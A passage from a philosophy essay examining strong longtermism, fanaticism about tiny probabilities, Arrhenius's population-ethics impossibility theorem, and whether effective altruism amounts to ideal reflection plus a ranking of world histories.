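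Larger practical conclusions depend on similar assumptions. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the long-run future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the argument most fully in *The case for strong longtermism*.

The argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. The paper's *Summary* supposes a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with at least ten billion lives per century. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion.

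Suppose a $1 million grant would raise humanity's chance of surviving this century by one in 100 billion, and that this would add roughly 1,000 lives to the expected total. The same money could save about 200 children from malaria at $5,000 each. If the lives count equally, the grant does more good in expectation, but the comparison needs several further premises.

One assumption is that Greenie's beliefs about the grant are precise enough to compare it with the malaria nets. If she can say only that the grant changes the chance of survival by between minus one and plus three in 100 billion, its expected effect ranges from 1,000 lives lost to 3,000 gained. The grant and the nets are then incomparable, as they are for people who think we are clueless about long-term effects.

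Another premise is that adding people to the world is good. This doesn't follow from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later writers have extended his approach to populations of different sizes, some along utilitarian lines and others giving priority to how actions affect particular people. Someone who cares how happy people are, but not whether more happy people exist, would reject this premise and ignore the 1,000 extra lives. She might still care whether future people live under a lasting tyranny. But preventing a tyranny would also change who is born, so she has to decide whether it is better for happier people to exist *instead* of unhappier ones.

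Heikkinen challenges the premise that small claims add up across people. On a non-aggregative view, we compare people's claims one at a time. A child who will otherwise die of malaria has a much stronger claim than someone whose chance of existing rises by one in 100 billion, and no number of the weaker claims outweighs the child's. On a partially aggregative view, we add up claims only if they are similar enough in strength. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of such views.

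An earlier abstract of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, quoted in *Thoughts on the case for strong longtermism*, describes the argument as quite robust to different views about population ethics, aggregation and decision theory. There are so many possible future people that the argument still holds after large changes in the numbers. If a future life counted for a hundredth of a present one, the nets would beat the grant, but the grant would win again if it were a thousand times as effective. A view on which small claims can't be added up is harder to accommodate, because no increase in the number of future people would change its conclusion.

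Even if the grant has better expected consequences, concluding that Greenie *ought* to choose it requires another premise. Greaves and MacAskill appeal to the principle that one ought to choose an option that is close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraints stand in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this principle extremely modest, because even moderate opponents of consequentialism let very high stakes override serious constraints. Someone can still reject it if she thinks that people have duties only to particular individuals, and that nobody has a complaint about an action without which he wouldn't have existed.

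The argument may also apply to fewer decisions than its supporters think. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argues that some features of our probabilities and decision rules limit the cases in which effects on the far future outweigh everything else. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find a gap between the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive view, and they don't decide which is more plausible. Even if one grant does more good than malaria nets, it doesn't follow that the next thousand grants would, or that Greenie should consider the far future when she chooses her lunch.

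### Tiny chances of enormous value

Some people would ignore a one in 100 billion change in the chance of survival because it is so small. Suppose we replace G with a gamble that has a one in a billion chance of success. If the prize is worth more than 10 billion and ideal self 1 goes by expected value, it will still prefer the gamble to restoring the river for certain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general thesis fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize would make a gamble with that probability of winning it better than the sure good. It also implies that a tiny chance of a terrible enough outcome can outweigh any sure good. Fanaticism follows from the premises that we should maximise expected value and that value has no upper or lower limit.

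Being cautious about risk doesn't prevent fanaticism. If self 1 squares the probability, it will refuse the gamble when the prize is worth 20 billion, but accept when the prize is worth more than 10 billion billion. Buchak's theory leads to fanaticism whenever utility is unbounded and a higher probability always gets a greater weight.

An opponent can deny that value is unbounded, for example by saying that the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A tiny chance of saving a vast number of people then no longer outweighs a good chance of saving many. But she has to prefer a 50 percent chance of saving 100,000 people to a 49.5 percent chance of saving eight billion, which seems absurd. It is also hard to see why saving one person should matter less because someone has already saved others. A defender of reflective standards may find this easier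 to accept than a realist would, because her ideal self might care about other people in this way.

Another option is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The threshold looks arbitrary, and the result can depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. A flood with a one in a million chance might be worth preventing, but if we divide it into a thousand equally likely kinds of flood, each has only a one in a billion chance and could fall below the threshold. Ignored risks also add up. Someone who takes 10,000 independent risks, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

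The encyclopedia also gives an argument *for* accepting tiny chances, adapted from Kacper Kowalczyk. It involves a million people and two options. The first gives one person, chosen at random, a benefit worth 1. The second is a gamble with a one in a million chance of giving everybody a benefit worth 1.01, and otherwise it does nothing. Each person has the same chance of a benefit either way, but the gamble's benefit is slightly larger. So by the Pareto principle for lotteries, the gamble is better than picking someone at random. If picking someone at random is as good as giving the benefit to Otto, then the gamble is also better than helping Otto for certain.

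Diamond's objection to Harsanyi doesn't help an opponent of fanaticism. If a fair lottery is *better* than giving the benefit to Otto, the gamble is still better than helping Otto. The opponent has to reject the Pareto principle, transitivity or the claim that choosing at random is at least as good as giving the benefit to Otto. But the argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism. It is compatible, for example, with maximising expected average welfare when there are limits to how well or badly anyone's life can go, which isn't fanatical in the stronger sense.

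The best objection to fanaticism may be that it leads people to prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the game saves two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds one to the expected number of lives saved, and there are infinitely many, so the expected number is infinite. Before the game, a person who maximises the expected number of lives saved prefers playing to saving any finite number for certain. Whatever the result, she would then give it up for another game, even if she had to pay to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a person will sometimes pay to avoid information. That is awkward for reflective standards, which treat having more information as an improvement.

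### Populations of different sizes

Longtermists often count additional lives as good, and the simplest way to do so is to add up everyone's welfare. By this measure, two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at a welfare of 1 each, have twice the total welfare of ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 each. The Repugnant Conclusion, as Derek Parfit named it, is that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

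One can also reach this conclusion in steps that seem harmless:

1. Start with the ten billion people at 100 and add 1.99 trillion people at 1. Their lives are worth living and nobody else is worse off, so the result seems at least as good.
2. Now give all two trillion people a welfare of 2. Total welfare rises from 2.99 trillion to 4 trillion, and everyone is equally well off, so this seems better.
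3. By transitivity, two trillion people at 2 are better than ten billion at 100.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others reject the first step and deny that it is good, or even neutral, to add people who are much worse off than everyone else. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, shows that the problem remains either way. He starts from a worse result, which he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the larger population contains ten billion people in agony, at −100 each, and three trillion at 1. Its total welfare is two trillion, twice that of the ten billion excellent lives. Someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one because she gives more weight to suffering than to happiness.

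Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can meet the following five conditions, given here in simplified form:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations have the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
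- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to the best-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: some number of lives at some level of suffering is so bad that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding those.
- Weak Quality Addition: for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with *any* number of barely good ones.

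In part of the proof, Arrhenius applies Non-Elitism repeatedly. Each use lowers one person slightly and raises many others. Together, these steps show that any number of people can fall from a high level to any lower one, as long as enough others rise to that lower level.

Ranking populations by total welfare meets the first four conditions but violates Weak Quality Addition, because enough barely good lives will outweigh any amount of suffering. Ranking populations by average welfare violates Weak Non-Sadism. If ten billion people have a welfare level of 100, adding one person in agony hardly changes the average, while adding ten billion people at 50 lowers it to 75, so on this view it is better to add the person in agony. The same is true of any number of lives in agony if the starting population is large enough.

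The theorem doesn't assume completeness, so allowing gaps in the ranking isn't enough to avoid its conclusion. Each condition requires certain comparisons, and a ranking that omits any of them violates it. Some philosophers instead deny that any finite series of slight differences connects an excellent life with a barely good one. They can then say that enough excellent lives outweigh any number of barely good ones. But our actions have uncertain effects on who will exist, and similar theorems about gambles over populations don't need the assumption these philosophers deny.

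An ideal self with a transitive ranking of populations must therefore reject at least one of the five conditions. Full information includes Arrhenius's theorem, so she would know this, but the theorem doesn't settle which to give up. This is a problem for the view that axioms get their authority from an ideal self's endorsement, because a well-informed person may find each of the five compelling on its own. If one ideal Greenie gives up Weak Quality Addition and another gives up Weak Non-Sadism, the Unanimity Rule combines their rankings into another transitive ranking, which must also violate at least one condition.

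### Effective altruism as Ideal Reflection plus a ranking

A commenter on Clifton's *Whose expected value?* proposes a much shorter route from reflection to action. They describe effective altruism as a practical version of Ideal Reflection, for people who accept some ranking of possible world histories and want guidance about what to do under uncertainty. They say ChatGPT edited the comment but nearly all the thoughts are their own. The comment has no special authority, but it clearly states a thesis that many people might find natural.

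As it stands, the formula fits people who aren't effective altruists. Otto might rank world histories by how many climbing halls his town has, defer to an ideal reasoner about how to get more of them, and act on the best evidence he can find. To exclude him, the commenter would have to specify a ranking that gives weight to everyone's welfare. The commenter admits that Ideal Reflection doesn't determine what people should value, so the ranking has to supply much of what makes someone an effective altruist.

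The formula also leaves out some effective altruists. Someone may give a tenth of her income to the Against Malaria Foundation because trials show that nets save lives, without having thought about an ideal reasoner. Clifton thinks only that effective altruists probably *should* think in terms of his principle, even if they don't now.

The claim is more plausible as a method for reaching the conclusions that effective altruists usually reach, but the method is incomplete. Greenie's two ideal selves each have a ranking, and she is willing to act under uncertainty, but she still can't choose between the river and the ash trees until she decides how to combine the rankings and how to treat risk. The commenter recognises part of this problem. Even utilitarians disagree about population ethics and about how much animals matter, and the commenter suggests that they cooperate by sharing methods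 and leaving these disagreements unsettled. That may be a good way to run a movement, but it leaves members without a shared ranking that could determine the movement's priorities.

Ideal Reflection might even lead effective altruists away from those priorities. *Whose expected value?* suggests that if people consistently asked what an ideal reasoner would conclude, they might become far more uncertain about the overall effects of their actions. Clifton thinks this is a good argument for having highly indeterminate beliefs and therefore being clueless. DiGiovanni, who starts from something close to Ideal Reflection and an impartial ranking, also concludes that we are clueless. To get the usual recommendations, effective altruists also need either beliefs definite enough to favour some actions or a rule for choosing without such beliefs.

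Many effective altruists also don't accept every conclusion that follows from a ranking and an expected-value rule. A discussion of *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* considers a norm of treating a conclusion as a sign of error if it is both speculative and fanatical. One participant doubts that the norm needs to discount speculative conclusions separately, because calculating expected values would already explain much of the caution. Ideal Reflection can accommodate the norm if speculative and fanatical conclusions are evidence of mistakes that an ideal reasoner would avoid. But if the ideal reasoner would also assign the highest expected value to a tiny chance of an enormous prize, people who still refuse the gamble need another reason, such as a limit on how much value they recognise.

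Finally, the formula doesn't determine how much anyone should give. Otto could accept an impartial ranking, go by expected value and know which charity does the most good, and still spend his bonus on a climbing holiday. To conclude that he should donate it, he needs something like Greaves and MacAskill's principle about high stakes, or a personal commitment to doing good.
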